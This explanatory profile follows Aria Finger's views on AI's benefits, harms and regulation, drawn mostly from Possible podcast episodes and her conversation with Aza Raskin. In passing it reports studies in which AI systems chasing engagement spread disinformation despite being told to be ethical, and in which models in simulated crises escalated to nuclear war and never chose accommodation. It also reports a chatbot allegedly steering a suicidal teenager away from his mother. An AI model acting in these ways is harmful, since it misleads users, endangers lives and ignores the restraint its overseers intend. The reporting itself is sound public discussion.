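# Aria Finger on AI: benefits, risks and governance

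## Who is Aria Finger, and where does she state her views on AI?

Aria Finger is chief of staff to Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, and hosts the podcast Possible with him. Before that, she spent about fifteen years at DoSomething.org, an American charity that recruits young people for volunteer campaigns, and ran it for the last five of them. Her degree is in economics and political science.

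Since 2023, Finger and Hoffman have used the show Possible to ask technologists, scholars and former officials what AI could do for medicine, schools, work and government. The show's guiding question is what happens if everything "breaks humanity's way". Finger mostly interviews, and she gives her own opinions on AI's benefits, its harms and who should set the rules in asides, in replies to guests, and on the few occasions when someone asks her the questions.

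### Career

Aria Finger joined DoSomething.org in 2005, straight from Washington University in St. Louis, when six people worked there. Her website lists her earlier posts at the charity, including business development, marketing and operations. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nancy Lublin, CEO of DoSomething.org Moves to Crisis Charity She Founded*, the charity appointed her to take over as chief executive at the end of October 2015. Her website describes 2019 and 2020 as her final two years in the job. This is consistent with Chief's profile of her successor, *DeNora Getachew* (2024), which dates Getachew's arrival to 2021.

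Two parts of Finger's work at DoSomething.org are relevant to what she later said about technology. First, she had to find out what would hold its members' interest online. They were teenagers and young adults, more than 5 million of them by her count. Her teams ran surveys and focus groups, but in a 2020 interview she said "implicit data" mattered more, meaning signals such as an overnight trend that no survey would catch. Second, the charity moved into politics under her. She raised over $11 million for the shift, and the charity registered more than 350,000 young voters.

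In 2013 she founded a consulting arm that advised companies on reaching young people through social causes. It was called TMI Strategy, the name in her Aspen Ideas Festival speaker profile, and later DoSomething Strategic. Its clients included Microsoft and Google, both now large AI developers, as well as Nike, Spotify and the Natural Resources Defense Council. She says the firm earned over $10 million and gave more than $5 million of that to the charity.

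Her current job spans Hoffman's "portfolio of investments, philanthropy, content efforts and more", according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Aria Finger*, a speaker biography from an education and technology conference. Her own website adds his political work. Her World Economic Forum profile, *Aria Finger*, still carried the chief of staff title in 2026, but the paragraph under it is years out of date. It says she runs DoSomething.org and sits on the boards of Change.org and Care for the Homeless, while her own site lists both board seats as past. She is a director of Ameelio, a technology nonprofit that works to end mass incarceration. She also has a lesser role, as a board observer, at Opportunity@Work, which tries to open jobs to people who have the skills but no college degree.

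### Hoffman's interests in AI

Finger's employer, Reid Hoffman, has a large personal stake in the industry they discuss on air. He was one of the major early investors in OpenAI, according to Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP* (2026), the introduction to a rebroadcast of one Possible episode. In *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*, Sternlicht (2023) also listed him as a former member of OpenAI's board and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock.

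Hoffman has started AI companies as well as funding them. He co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, according to Ries in *Reid Hoffman*. Inflection makes the chatbot Pi and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Hoffman also co-founded Manas AI, which uses AI to look for new drugs. Manas has come up on the podcast more than once. In an episode of 27 May 2026, Hoffman described its work to Finger and argued that medicine could be one of the largest opportunities in AI.

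So when Finger questions Hoffman about AI, she is questioning the man she works for, sometimes about companies he partly owns. This relationship is not evidence of what she believes or why, and his opinions cannot be taken as hers. He has published books' worth of argument on several subjects that she has addressed in only a sentence or two.

### How Possible works

The podcast began as a series of guest interviews that also featured GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. At the launch, Reid Hoffman presented it as "another kind of guest". For each episode, GPT-4 wrote a short story set in a hopeful future, which the hosts and guest used as a starting point. In the early seasons, Hoffman and Finger also held debriefs in which they discussed an interview between themselves. These debriefs are relevant to Finger's views because she took part in the discussion rather than only asking questions.

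Until spring 2024, the show came out in seasons of about a dozen episodes. In Possible's *Introducing* (2024), a three-minute trailer from 23 April, the hosts announced that it would run all year. New episodes would appear every Wednesday from 1 May, according to the producer's notice, Wonder Media Network's *Introducing*, and every other week's episode would feature "Reid's latest takes" on AI and industry. These alternate episodes, which the hosts call Reid Riffs, have no outside guest. Between guest episodes, "Aria interviews her co-host", according to the feed description of Hoffman's *Possible* (2023).

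The show made its first live recording, a discussion of AI literacy, at the ASU+GSV Summit in San Diego. It was released in May 2024 as Possible's *Pat Yongpradit on AI literacy and computer science education* (2024).

The show kept using AI tools after the GPT-4 stories. It has used them to supply background facts, question guests and give demonstrations. When Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard scholar of data privacy, was a guest in February 2025, Pi listed the elements of a social contract for an age of technology, and Sweeney responded. A month later, Pi explained an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener to Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The feed's description names two tools, GPT-4 and Pi, both from companies in which Hoffman had an interest.

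Finger is also absent from some episodes. Hoffman interviewed the primatologist Jane Goodall alone in May 2025, and the notes for his 2026 conversations with the artist Beeple and with Satya Nadella of Microsoft mention him but not Finger.

### What counts as her view

The fullest text of Finger talking about AI is a conversation with Aza Raskin on the podcast Possible. Raskin designed infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a user moves down a page, and now speaks for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of products built to capture attention. He also works on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication. He first came on the show to discuss that project, and he was its first repeat guest. Possible released the conversation on 19 November 2025, and the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast it on 5 February 2026 as episode 127 of its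 own podcast, Your Undivided Attention.

Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP* includes a full transcript of the rebroadcast, which lasts a little over an hour. The tone is friendly, since Raskin and Hoffman have known each other for almost two decades. The transcript contains errors, such as "open hire moment" where Finger evidently said "Oppenheimer moment".

A claim that Finger makes in the first person is her position. For example, about a quarter of the way in, she interrupted the two men to describe how hard she found it to stay off Twitter, then said, "I don't want to live in a nanny state". No one had asked her about state interference. The statement commits her to opposing too much of it, though it leaves open which rules she would accept.

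Finger endorses a view when she explicitly agrees with another speaker. When Raskin proposed that social media companies tune their systems so that each political camp comes to see the other more accurately, Finger replied, "I love it." She compared the idea to the scorecards Hoffman favours, which set a measured result for a company to reach and let it choose the method. A host's praise is weaker evidence of her views than a claim she volunteers, because hosts are polite. But here her agreement was more than courtesy, because she gave a reason for it, that the approach keeps agency in the company's hands.

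Finger's questions and her summaries of other people's opinions don't establish what she thinks herself. For example, she asked Raskin about the latest pause letter, an open letter calling for a halt to the development of advanced AI until it can be shown to be safe, and whether he thought it was time for a pause. After he answered, she summarized his position: "So needless to say, you are for the pause?" Raskin rejected the summary, saying that the choice between pausing and not pausing reduced a larger argument about how to develop the technology. Finger moved the discussion to Hoffman, her employer, who called pause letters "frankly dumb". She didn't give her own view in this exchange, so it would be a guess to say that she sympathizes with a pause or shares Hoffman's contempt for the letters.

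Some of Finger's questions also assert her own views. She asked Hoffman which institution he would redesign to keep up with technology, and explained that institutions "right now are not up to the task". Hoffman answered that he would choose government in principle, but that medicine was more feasible.

The same caution applies to what other people report about her. In his introduction to the rebroadcast, Raskin told listeners that neither Hoffman nor Finger "seemed to see the inherent risk" as he does in optimising for engagement, which means designing a product to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible. Raskin disagrees with them, and his impression seems at odds with Finger's own account, in the same recording, of losing half an hour at a time to Twitter. Her words are better evidence of her views where the two conflict.

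### Where she speaks for herself

Apart from the Raskin transcript, the most promising episode is Possible's *Reflections on AI and season two* (2024), a 58-minute look back at the second season by its hosts, released on 31 January that year. Its notes list a segment of just over two minutes on Finger's favourite applications of AI, an earlier one on new developments that both hosts liked, and three and a half minutes on whether government is equipped to regulate AI. The questions came from listeners, from Pi and ChatGPT, and from the hosts themselves, so a given question may not be Finger's own. The notes also link to a transcript.

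Most of the Possible catalogue is in the same position. Its notes regularly direct listeners to transcripts on the podcast's website, although those for the Manas episode of 27 May 2026 do not. The notes are a poor guide to Finger's opinions. They list the subjects discussed, and when they attribute an argument, it is usually to Hoffman or the guest. A typical entry in Hoffman's feed, for 13 May 2026, begins with "Reid and Aria" exploring trust, money and work, but then describes only Hoffman's part, in which he explains why cryptocurrency could serve AI agents and answers listeners about low-quality AI content. The notes to a May 2025 episode with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, include the question of whether children should be using AI, but not either host's answer.

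Finger also gave a talk at a Boardroom Club conference in July 2025, and Shannon Farley interviewed her for Forbes. Both are more useful than the podcast for learning her views, because her role in them is to give answers. The biography on her website describes her career in detail, down to individual charity campaigns, but does not mention AI.

Counts of her appearances overstate the record. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Aria Finger*, an automated index, lists 73 episodes across 21 podcasts up to May 2025. But the index starts in 2017, six years before Possible began, and mixes mentions with appearances. It includes the Goodall interview, which Hoffman conducted without her.

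## What good does she expect from AI, and who should benefit?

The benefit of AI that Finger has described most directly is software that does people's work for them. She has also praised a plan to use AI to reduce political misunderstanding. She treats AI's arrival as certain but thinks its benefits depend on how companies design their products. She has said much less about who should benefit, although Possible has often covered welfare, schools and public services.

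### AI that does people's work

In Possible's *Making sense of the layoff wave* (2026), a Reid Riffs episode from 11 February, Finger asked Hoffman about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had gone viral in the previous few weeks. She said OpenClaw could act across a user's inbox, calendar, files and browser. "This is the dream for AI to be actually doing work for people," she said, because an agent gets things done, while a chatbot only trades messages with its user.

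She was more guarded about the claim that such tools were the first "AI employees", which she called the hype. She also raised the security problem that an agent may need access to a user's email and credit cards, which gives attackers a way in. "None of this is safe," she said. Her colleagues had disagreed about OpenClaw on a team call. Some had already downloaded it, some were nervous, and others suggested running it on a separate computer that held none of their files.

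Finger asked what it would take for a mainstream audience to trust an AI agent with its email and then its credit card. Hoffman predicted that people would at first hold back and demand near-perfect safety, then adopt agents quickly once they saw what others were getting done with them. He compared this to email, which people use despite phishing. Finger replied "No, absolutely" and changed the subject, which is weak evidence that she agrees with the whole forecast.

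She was firmer about the need to start using AI. Hoffman had been advising graduates in a poor market for entry-level jobs to learn the tools. Finger added that the one certainty was that AI was coming, "and so we better be using it." A list of quotations published with the Possible transcript credits this line to Hoffman, but in the transcript it comes from the other speaker, whom he addresses as Aria. She then put the advice in the words of a job applicant: "Hire me because I know what's up." The two hosts agreed that such a graduate could help an employer move to AI. The graduate's gain is partly an advantage over other applicants, though, so it would shrink if everyone took the advice.

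In another example, Hoffman said that he and Finger use AI to release the Reid Riffs episodes of their podcast in many languages. He said that without AI they would have had to hire a whole group of people, and would not have done it at all.

### Helping people understand each other and take part

Three months earlier, in her conversation with Aza Raskin, Finger took her examples mostly from social media. The examples changed partly because Raskin is a critic of social media and OpenClaw was in the news in February.

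The use of AI she praised most warmly in that conversation was Raskin's plan to shrink the "perception gap", the difference between what members of a political group believe and what their opponents think they believe. In the transcript from the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin gives rough figures from memory. He said Republicans guess that 85 or 90 percent of Democrats think all police are bad, when the true share is less than about 10 percent, and that Democrats make similar mistakes about Republicans.

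Raskin's plan starts with a survey in which each group states its beliefs and the other groups guess them. A company would then train a model to assess whether a set of posts improves or worsens people's guesses, and would tune its feed to improve them. No one would have to decide whether a particular post was true. He still expected the method to catch hate speech and disinformation, because he thinks both depend on a false picture of the other side.

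Finger supported the plan with an example of her own. If a company found that promoting vaccine conspiracies made people distrust the other side for inaccurate reasons, it would need to change its behaviour. The plan has a limit here that she did not discuss. A false claim about vaccines would count against the company only if it distorted people's view of one another, so a post that misled readers only about vaccines could pass.

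Near the end of the conversation, Raskin said that people who hear his account of the world's problems almost always ask how they can help. He has no good answer, because it depends on the person's skills, resources and current work. He wondered whether AI could weigh those factors and help people find a role in something larger. "I couldn't agree more," Finger said. She rejected the idea that everyone is apathetic, since everyone was asking her what they could do. She admitted that she had no good answer either and suggested that they "try to build one."

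This is a natural interest for someone who spent fifteen years recruiting young volunteers, and it is the closest she came in that conversation to proposing an AI project. But only Raskin connected it to AI. Finger offered to build an answer to the question and did not say what form it would take.

She had discussed an AI project for DoSomething itself a year and a half earlier, at the live recording with Pat Yongpradit of Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools. Possible's notes to the episode include the question of what project she would run there "through the lens of AI", but not her answer. Possible's running order for the January 2024 episode lists her favourite AI applications as a topic, straight after a discussion of how AI could help create more empathy and humanity, but does not include her choices.

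### Schools, public services and medicine

Many episodes of Possible are about public services or people whom technology has served badly. *Phaedra Ellis-Lamkins on the future of social welfare* (2023) features the chief executive of Promise, a company that works on how people receive welfare in its client states. Its subjects include bias and using AI to close gaps in access.

The conversation with Yongpradit was mainly about education. During the recording, he unveiled an AI assistant that helps computer science teachers grade assignments, and he and the hosts also discussed guardrails for AI in the classroom. According to Possible's description, they talked about "why school-wide bans on AI are a terrible idea". This wording suggests that all three opposed bans, but the description does not quote Finger or give her reasons.

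In Possible's *Nick Thompson on our AI future* (2024), Finger interviewed Hoffman and Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, about subjects including the use of AI to make democracy work better and society more equal. That November, in Possible's *Reid riffs on AI and public service technology* (2024), she asked Hoffman how else AI could support public infrastructure. The question followed an interview with Devshi Mehrotra, a co-founder of JusticeText, which makes software that helps public defenders review recorded evidence.

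The subjects ranged more widely in early 2025. According to the episode descriptions in Ivy.fm's index, Latanya Sweeney discussed public interest technology and how to open it to more people. Dana Griffin talked about Eldera, her platform that matches children with older mentors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind covered medicine and protein folding, and Andrew Bosworth of Meta presented wearable devices as an equalising technology. None of the descriptions gives Finger's opinion of the guests' projects or claims.

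Hoffman made the fullest proposal on medicine. In the conversation with Raskin, he argued that companies could put a medical assistant on every phone within months if the liability laws were right. He estimated that it could reach about five billion people because the computing cost of each answer is fairly low. Raskin said that medicine was one of the clearest areas where he saw "almost all upside". Finger had prompted the proposal by asking Hoffman which institution he would redesign, but she did not comment on his answer before putting the question to Raskin. In February 2026, she also did not comment on Hoffman's suggestion that a cheap or free AI legal assistant could check anyone's rental agreement.

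Finger's clearest statement about who gets to benefit from a technology is about women on LinkedIn. She told Raskin and Hoffman that, in the company's early days, Hoffman had said it would not survive if women who joined were "hit on" in every other message. She said LinkedIn responded with a zero-tolerance policy and banned offenders for life. Finger argued that such a rule is worth having even if it reduces engagement somewhat, because women feel comfortable and users come to trust the site. She said that in her twenty years as a member, no one had ever hit on her there.

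Her argument is partly about fairness and partly commercial. A site open to everyone can still drive some people away, and she argues that the company gains in the long run by preventing this. Her evidence is slight, however. She relied on a story she had read and her own experience as one user, and she was praising LinkedIn to its founder.

### A conditional optimism

Finger told the LinkedIn story to support her broader point that technology "is not good or bad inherently", as she put it in the Center for Humane Technology transcript. She said its effects depend on how people design it and what they optimise it for. This means AI can turn out well if people make good choices, but she didn't predict that they would.

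The premise of the podcast is conditional too. On his website, Reid Hoffman introduced it as a discussion of what humanity could get right "if we leverage technology—and our collective effort—effectively". The ASU+GSV Summit announcement of the live recording promised both a sketch of the brightest future and an outline of what it would take to reach it. Finger closed by asking Raskin what was possible in the next fifteen years if everything went well for humanity, and then what the first step should be. Asking about a first step would be pointless if a good outcome were assured. But she introduced this as the show's usual final question, so her unscripted remarks are better evidence of what she thinks.

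Finger made one of those remarks after Raskin said he worried that poachers and factory farms might use his work on animal communication to exploit the animals it was meant to help people understand. She agreed that people have often used inventions in ways no one expected, and said that "we have to be thinking about all those different outcomes". So she does not assume that an inventor's good intentions will decide how people use the invention. In February 2026, she was certain only that AI is coming.

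Raskin's main objection was that people may lose the ability to choose well. He argued that any company that holds back for ethical reasons loses to competitors that do not, and that AI will make this worse by finding every winning strategy. He cited *Moloch's Bargain*, a Stanford paper in which AI systems competed for likes, sales and engagement on social media after being told to be ethical and not to lie. As he recalled, the systems gained about 8 percent in engagement while increasing disinformation by 188 percent.

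Finger responded that the night before, she had been trying to teach her four-year-old that cheating was bad, and he had concluded that "cheating is good because I like winning". She asked Raskin whether AI merely reflects human values or changes them, and whether people could set the conditions so that AI systems pursue socially useful aims. Raskin answered that AI both amplifies and changes human values, and that competition needs limits.

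The LinkedIn story she told later is the closest she came to a rebuttal, since it describes a company that chose trust over some short-term engagement. But it fits Raskin's account equally well. He said that "incentives eat intentions," meaning that inventors get a short period at the start to shape how people will use a product before commercial pressure takes over. LinkedIn's rule dates from its early days, so the example shows that a founder can make such a choice, but not that a large company racing others would do the same.

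Raskin also touched on who would own the gains. He described the prize in the AI race as control of the world economy, including human labour worth a hundred trillion dollars. If he is right, most of the wealth could go to the winner even if it designs its products well. He raised this to explain why AI companies cut corners on safety, rather than to complain about inequality. Finger replied by asking whether he supported a pause, and did not discuss how people should share the wealth.

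## Which harms concern her?

The harm Finger has described in most detail is her own inability to stop reading her Twitter feed. While discussing simulated nuclear wars, she said that AI training must include mercy and compassion. She is fairly hopeful about jobs. She has asked more questions than she has answered about children and the danger of a catastrophe.

### The Twitter feed

In the conversation with Aza Raskin, Hoffman asked why social media should be worse than television, and mentioned Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, a critique of television's effect on public life. Finger answered first. In the Center for Humane Technology transcript, she says a person can open Twitter "and 30 minutes later you're like, 'What happened to my life?'" She didn't think television had this effect, perhaps because a viewer opts in to something with a set length, such as a film or a 20-minute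 show.

For about ten years, Finger mostly read Twitter without posting much, using a feed of accounts she had chosen herself. Six months before the recording, she switched to the "For You" tab, where Twitter's software picks the posts, including many from accounts the user does not follow. Since then, she said, Twitter had been "a black hole for me". She said it did not make her unhappy, and that she loved the site and enjoyed the jokes and comments. But she thinks of herself as disciplined, was embarrassed that she could not limit her use, and suspected that she would have to give up Twitter altogether.

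Her account is useful because the same person used the same service before and after, which makes it more likely that the selection of posts was responsible. But it is one person's recollection, and part of the effect may come from the endless supply of posts, since a feed of chosen accounts runs out of new ones sooner. Her contrast with television is weaker, because viewers can also spend a whole evening on a streaming service without meaning to, even if each episode has an end. A few minutes earlier, Raskin had quoted Reed Hastings of Netflix as saying that his company's main competitor was sleep.

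Raskin told Finger she was up against tens of thousands of engineers and some of the largest supercomputers, trained on the behaviour of three billion people. "That's not a fair fight," he said. "Oh, well, I lose," she replied. He argued that technology companies should owe users a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that stops doctors and lawyers from exploiting people who know less than they do. Finger did not take up the idea. When Hoffman joked about "our Twitter addiction", she said she was dealing with it. She had called the situation "bad", but she talked about it largely as a failure of her own discipline, while also worrying about a "nanny state".

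### Design, goals and incentives

Finger thinks a technology's effects depend on its design and goals. Her experience with Twitter fits this view, since the service affected her quite differently depending on how it chose posts.

She had also asked Raskin whether advertising was the real problem, a question that came out of "a very heated discussion" at the recent Masters of Scale Summit. She pointed out that Gmail carries advertising and Raskin uses it every day, and she wondered whether Facebook would be just as harmful if it dropped advertising and charged $20 a month. Raskin answered that the problem was making money from engagement, with or without advertising, and gave subscription-funded Netflix as his example. His answer supports her claim because he blames the goal a company pursues.

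Her remark that people often use inventions in unexpected ways limits her claim about design, though, because if they do, even a careful designer can produce a harmful product. Raskin's worry about poachers had prompted the remark. He wanted a term for the ethics of a whole ecosystem, meaning the combined effect of everyone who uses a technology, because his colleagues kept returning to their own responsible use.

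Raskin went further, objecting that commercial incentives soon overpower good intentions. He had created infinite scroll before social media existed, and he described the founders of the social networks as people who care. He said companies add features such as beauty filters and short videos because a competitor will if they do not. He therefore thought Silicon Valley should spend less time debating product features and more time changing the incentives for all companies at once. Hoffman agreed in part, adding that incentives defeat intentions "at scale". Finger did not answer the objection directly, but she moved the discussion from designers' choices to outside limits on them by asking both men which regulation they would introduce first.

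Raskin said that neither host seemed to see the inherent risk of optimising for engagement "the way that Tristan and I do", referring to Tristan Harris, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology. Finger's account of Twitter suggests that she sees some risk, but Raskin was comparing the hosts' view with his and Harris's, not necessarily saying that she saw none.

Raskin believes that products built for engagement change people's character, because a system that seeks reactions makes its users more reactive and teaches them to need attention. Finger complained of lost time but also said the feed made her happy. She did not say that it had changed her character, or that engagement is a harmful goal for every product. Hoffman is further from Raskin's view than Finger is. He said he tends to be "very positive" about using game techniques to hold people's attention, as long as the result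 is productive.

### Jobs

In spring 2025, the Possible episode *Reid riffs on PBCs, jobs and automation, and AI access for kids* covered both jobs and children's access to AI. Its description begins with Hoffman's defence of OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Finger's own opinions about jobs are easier to find in two episodes from February 2026.

In the Possible episode of 11 February, she opened with bad news about the American job market. Employers had announced 108,000 job cuts in January, the most for any January since the Great Recession and 120 percent more than the year before. Amazon, UPS and Dow accounted for almost half of the cuts. She said that some people blamed AI, but that many of the workers who lost their jobs said they had been using it themselves.

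Hoffman replied that almost everyone he had asked who had an industry-wide view had seen no evidence yet of AI replacing workers. He blamed the layoffs on reorganisations after COVID and unpredictable tariffs, and thought companies liked to cite AI because it made layoffs look like a sign of strength. Finger said "Right" and summed up that AI had not been responsible so far, or at least that people should not have blamed it, "but we might see it in 26 and 27". This sounds like agreement, although she was also leading into her next question, about which industry would lose jobs first. She later asked whether the layoffs were due to AI or to "disastrous tariff policies", so she evidently took the tariff explanation seriously.

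She gave a fuller opinion a week later, in Possible's *Does AI really save time?* (2026). The episode began with a Harvard Business Review article arguing that AI raises the pace and volume of work without saving people time. Finger found the article "sort of hopeful". People had feared that no tasks would be left for humans, and if AI only increases output, "that's good for the future of jobs". She expected everyone to do better work, without massive disruption.

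Finger was optimistic about AI, but she said managers could waste the gain from it by creating busywork or demanding five drafts of something nobody needs. She also raised the problem of "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software from a plain description. Experienced engineers may then have to spend time fixing the results and checking them for security risks. A worker who used AI to finish their work in an hour a week would probably not keep the job for long.

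More output protects jobs only if someone wants the extra output. In the 11 February episode, Hoffman said he knew of small businesses where one person could now do the work of three, and the other two moved on to neglected tasks. But he also expected large companies to try to replace 70 percent of their customer service costs, and a company has little use for more customer service than its customers need. Finger's argument therefore holds for the small businesses but not for the call centres. She had asked Hoffman about early job losses herself, but she did not return to them when she explained why she was hopeful.

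She has been more reserved about longer-term forecasts. In the 18 February episode, she described two widely shared essays. One predicted huge disruption to white-collar work within one to five years, and the other argued that much AI use only feels productive. She asked Hoffman where he stood without choosing between them herself.

In Possible's *The AI Kept Choosing War* (11 March 2026), she asked whether a company that advertised a job for an AI agent, and offered $10,000 a month to the developer who maintained it, was pulling a stunt or showing an early version of a new labour market. A week later, in Possible's *Humans secretly prefer AI writing* (2026), she relayed a warning from Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, that technology companies might be nationalised if they predicted mass white-collar job losses while refusing to align with national security interests.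 She asked how seriously to take him, but didn't say whether she expected such losses.

### Children and AI companions

Finger herself has said little about what AI might do to children. The closest she came in 2025 was in discussing AI companions, after Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had suggested that AI friends could ease loneliness. According to the notes to Possible's *Reid riffs on AI companions, human friends, and age gates* (2025), Hoffman and Finger discussed "why AIs can be great companions but not great friends". This wording credits both hosts with the distinction. A machine-written summary of the episode explains that friendship has to go both ways and lists worries about manipulation and children's development, but it doesn't identify who raised them.

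In the Raskin conversation, she asked whether companies could easily recognise users under 18 and keep them away from Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, or from erotica on ChatGPT. She said the subject had come up a lot for her recently. She referred to "things that should only be 18 plus", so she seems to accept that some uses of AI are unsuitable for minors. It is unclear whether she would include all of Character.AI, since her examples were restrictions that other people had proposed.

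Hoffman and Raskin had already disagreed about the most serious harm, suicide. Hoffman suspected that chatbots had prevented more suicides than they had caused, because developers train them to be supportive and they are available late at night. Raskin answered that only the companies could know, and that they had reason not to look, since finding a problem would create legal liability. He disclosed that he and his colleagues had been expert witnesses in some of the suicide lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. He described the case of Adam Raine, who took his own life after confiding in ChatGPT. In Raskin's view, the chatbot had discouraged the boy from turning to his mother, and he called this an obvious outcome of a business built on engagement.

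Finger made her claim that technology is neither good nor bad in itself shortly after this, once Hoffman had objected that OpenAI did not yet have an engagement business model. She did not comment on the case or on Hoffman's guess about suicides. She agreed with both men that companies should disclose more, and told the story about LinkedIn and the harassment of women. So her view of design covers chatbots as well as social media, but she illustrated it with a much milder harm than the one Raskin had just described.

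### Catastrophic risk

Finger asked Raskin about a pause letter released "a few weeks ago", probably the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. She said that many people feared AI without clear safeguards could be disastrous for humanity, and that they compared the present with the "Oppenheimer moment", when physicists built the atomic bomb.

Raskin called the race to build AI an existential threat because companies are deploying systems they cannot control, and he wanted them to coordinate. Hoffman thought the chance of disaster was above zero, but that a pause would slow only the developers who care about safety. So he preferred to reduce the risk while the race continues.

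Finger gave no verdict on the letter in this conversation, but she mentioned that she and Hoffman had recently discussed it on Reid Riffs. That episode is the most likely place to find her view. In the sources consulted, she states no position on a general pause, either then or later.

In the Possible episode of 11 March 2026, Finger discussed a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the US Department of War. According to Hoffman, the company had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and had said the models were not ready to make lethal decisions on their own. Finger observed that founders usually boast about their technology, so "we should probably trust them" when they say it is not ready. She went on to say, "We should pause." She may have been speaking for herself or voicing what such a founder would say, but either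 way the remark concerns one military use of AI. Her reasoning is sensible, since a company has little to gain by understating its product to a customer, but it offers no protection when a company says that its weapons are ready.

In the same episode, she described a study from King's College London in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. By her account, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of situations, and full strategic nuclear war broke out in 76 percent. She thought the most important finding was perhaps that no model ever chose accommodation or surrender. She asked whether the models were at fault or were reflecting a human tradition of nuclear deterrence more aggressive than people had realised.

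Hoffman blamed the training material. He said that strategists write their analyses to correct for human fear and anger, and that a model trained on those analyses does not acquire the human restraint their readers already have. He recalled conversations at the Vatican about whether an AI system used in criminal justice would need a sense of mercy. Finger agreed and extended the point from courts and diplomacy to AI in general. She said mercy and compassion had to be part of the training because "we can't just build sort of smart machines." Hoffman had left open whether developers can teach a model mercy, and Finger did not say how they would check that they had succeeded.

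## Should governments or companies set the rules?

Finger wants technology companies to answer to someone outside them, but she would let them decide how to comply. Most of the evidence comes from her conversation with Aza Raskin, in which she objected to a "nanny state", said today's institutions aren't up to the task, called transparency the starting point, and praised scorecards. She has also defended limits that a company adopts voluntarily. In the sources consulted, she does not back any particular law.

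### Protecting adults from themselves

Finger mentioned the nanny state while describing how much of her time Twitter takes up. In the Center for Humane Technology transcript, she defines it as a state "where people say you shouldn't be on Twitter because you don't have discipline".

Finger's objection is narrow, since the rule she rejects would restrict adult users for their own good. A different rule could restrict the company, for example by requiring Twitter to open on posts from accounts the user has chosen and show its own selection only on request. Finger didn't propose this, but her experience supports it. She said moving to the "For You" tab was like a light switch, and that she didn't know what to do about the result.

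Rules for companies can still take away something users like, and Finger loves Twitter. A regulator that made the site less absorbing for her sake would be overriding a choice she makes every day, though less openly than a ban would. One possible test is whether users would choose the limit for themselves in a calmer moment. Finger might well choose this limit, since she suspected she would have to give up Twitter altogether.

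### Weak institutions and a duty to answer questions

After Raskin called for "real serious transparency laws" and Hoffman agreed that companies should have to answer a set list of questions, Finger said transparency was "very much the starting point" and that people should at least be able to agree on the questions. She criticised institutions immediately afterwards, when she asked Hoffman which one he would redesign.

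If she is right about the institutions, it is unclear who would read the companies' answers and act on them. Hoffman's version relies on the government. He would require the major companies to give audited answers, some public and others only for confidential government review. He compared this to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said required companies to have a security plan but not to reveal it. He thought the requirement alone would make companies put some organisational effort into security.

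Raskin relied less on officials. He wanted independent researchers to have access, and he didn't want companies to frame the questions, since a small change to a statistic can make a problem look big or small.

Transparency is a sensible place to start if regulators are weak, because they can ask how a product affects people without knowing how to design a better one. But the questions have to make companies measure those effects. Raskin said that companies had dismantled many of their trust and safety teams, the staff who look for harm to users, because lawmakers used the teams' findings against executives called to testify. A law that only made companies reveal what they already knew would reward those that had stopped looking for harm. Finger's "set of questions" could address this problem, but she did not suggest any questions.

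She also didn't say which institutions she had in mind. Hoffman chose government because it shapes all other institutions, but thought political fights would make it very hard to redesign. Raskin agreed about government and wanted new institutions to help groups with shared aims work together, because nobody funds that coordination.

Finger has not given up on existing institutions. According to Hoffman's podcast feed, she and Hoffman highlighted the winner of the Trust in American Institutions Challenge in a 15 April 2026 episode, as a case for using AI to make institutions more transparent and accountable. Six weeks later they discussed how governments could use AI to provide public goods. Both episode descriptions credit the hosts jointly, so they are weaker evidence of her views than her own words to Raskin.

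### How a scorecard would work

Finger's most specific idea about regulation is the scorecard. She credits it to Hoffman and applied it to Raskin's plan for shrinking the perception gap. In her words, the company gets a scorecard "and what we want you to hit and you figure it out".

To use Raskin's figures as an example, suppose a survey finds that 10 percent of Democrats think all police are bad, while Republicans guess that 85 percent do. An outside body could tell a social media platform to reduce this 75-point gap to 60 points among its users within a year, and set similar targets for other beliefs and for Democrats' guesses about Republicans. These targets are invented, as neither Raskin nor Finger suggested any.

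The platform would then look for the cause. In Finger's vaccine example, conspiracy posts might have led Democrats to believe that nearly all Republicans reject vaccines. The platform could stop recommending the posts, show users more typical Republicans, or try something else. At the end of the year, the outside body would repeat the survey.

This differs from self-governance because the company cannot choose its own goal or drop it when it becomes expensive. Finger's words about such a company, "need to change your behavior", suggest an obligation. This approach also differs from detailed regulation, in which an agency might list forbidden posts or dictate how the feed ranks posts. Governments treat car exhaust similarly when they limit emissions and leave engine design to the manufacturer.

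The approach fits Finger's other views. It avoids the nanny state as she described it, because no one tells users what they may read. It also requires less of weak institutions, because officials would not need to understand the platform's software or decide whether a post is true.

Measuring the result fairly would be difficult, however, because people also form their picture of the other party from television, politicians and relatives. The gap could widen in an election year even if a platform had improved its feed, or narrow for reasons unrelated to the platform. An auditor could deal with this by randomly assigning users to different versions of the feed and comparing their guesses, but would need the company's cooperation.

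Raskin's trained model would give results faster than a survey, but the company might learn to score well on the model without informing anyone. A platform could also game a survey by showing its users the right answers to the questions, which would improve its score without changing their wider picture of their opponents.

Later in the conversation, when asked for a belief that his peers would find controversial, Raskin said that AI built to optimise a fixed objective will not produce the world people want and always ends in some version of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. His plan for social media also sets a fixed objective. It may still be a better objective than engagement, but the body in charge would have to keep checking for side effects and revise the scorecard. Finger did not raise the conflict.

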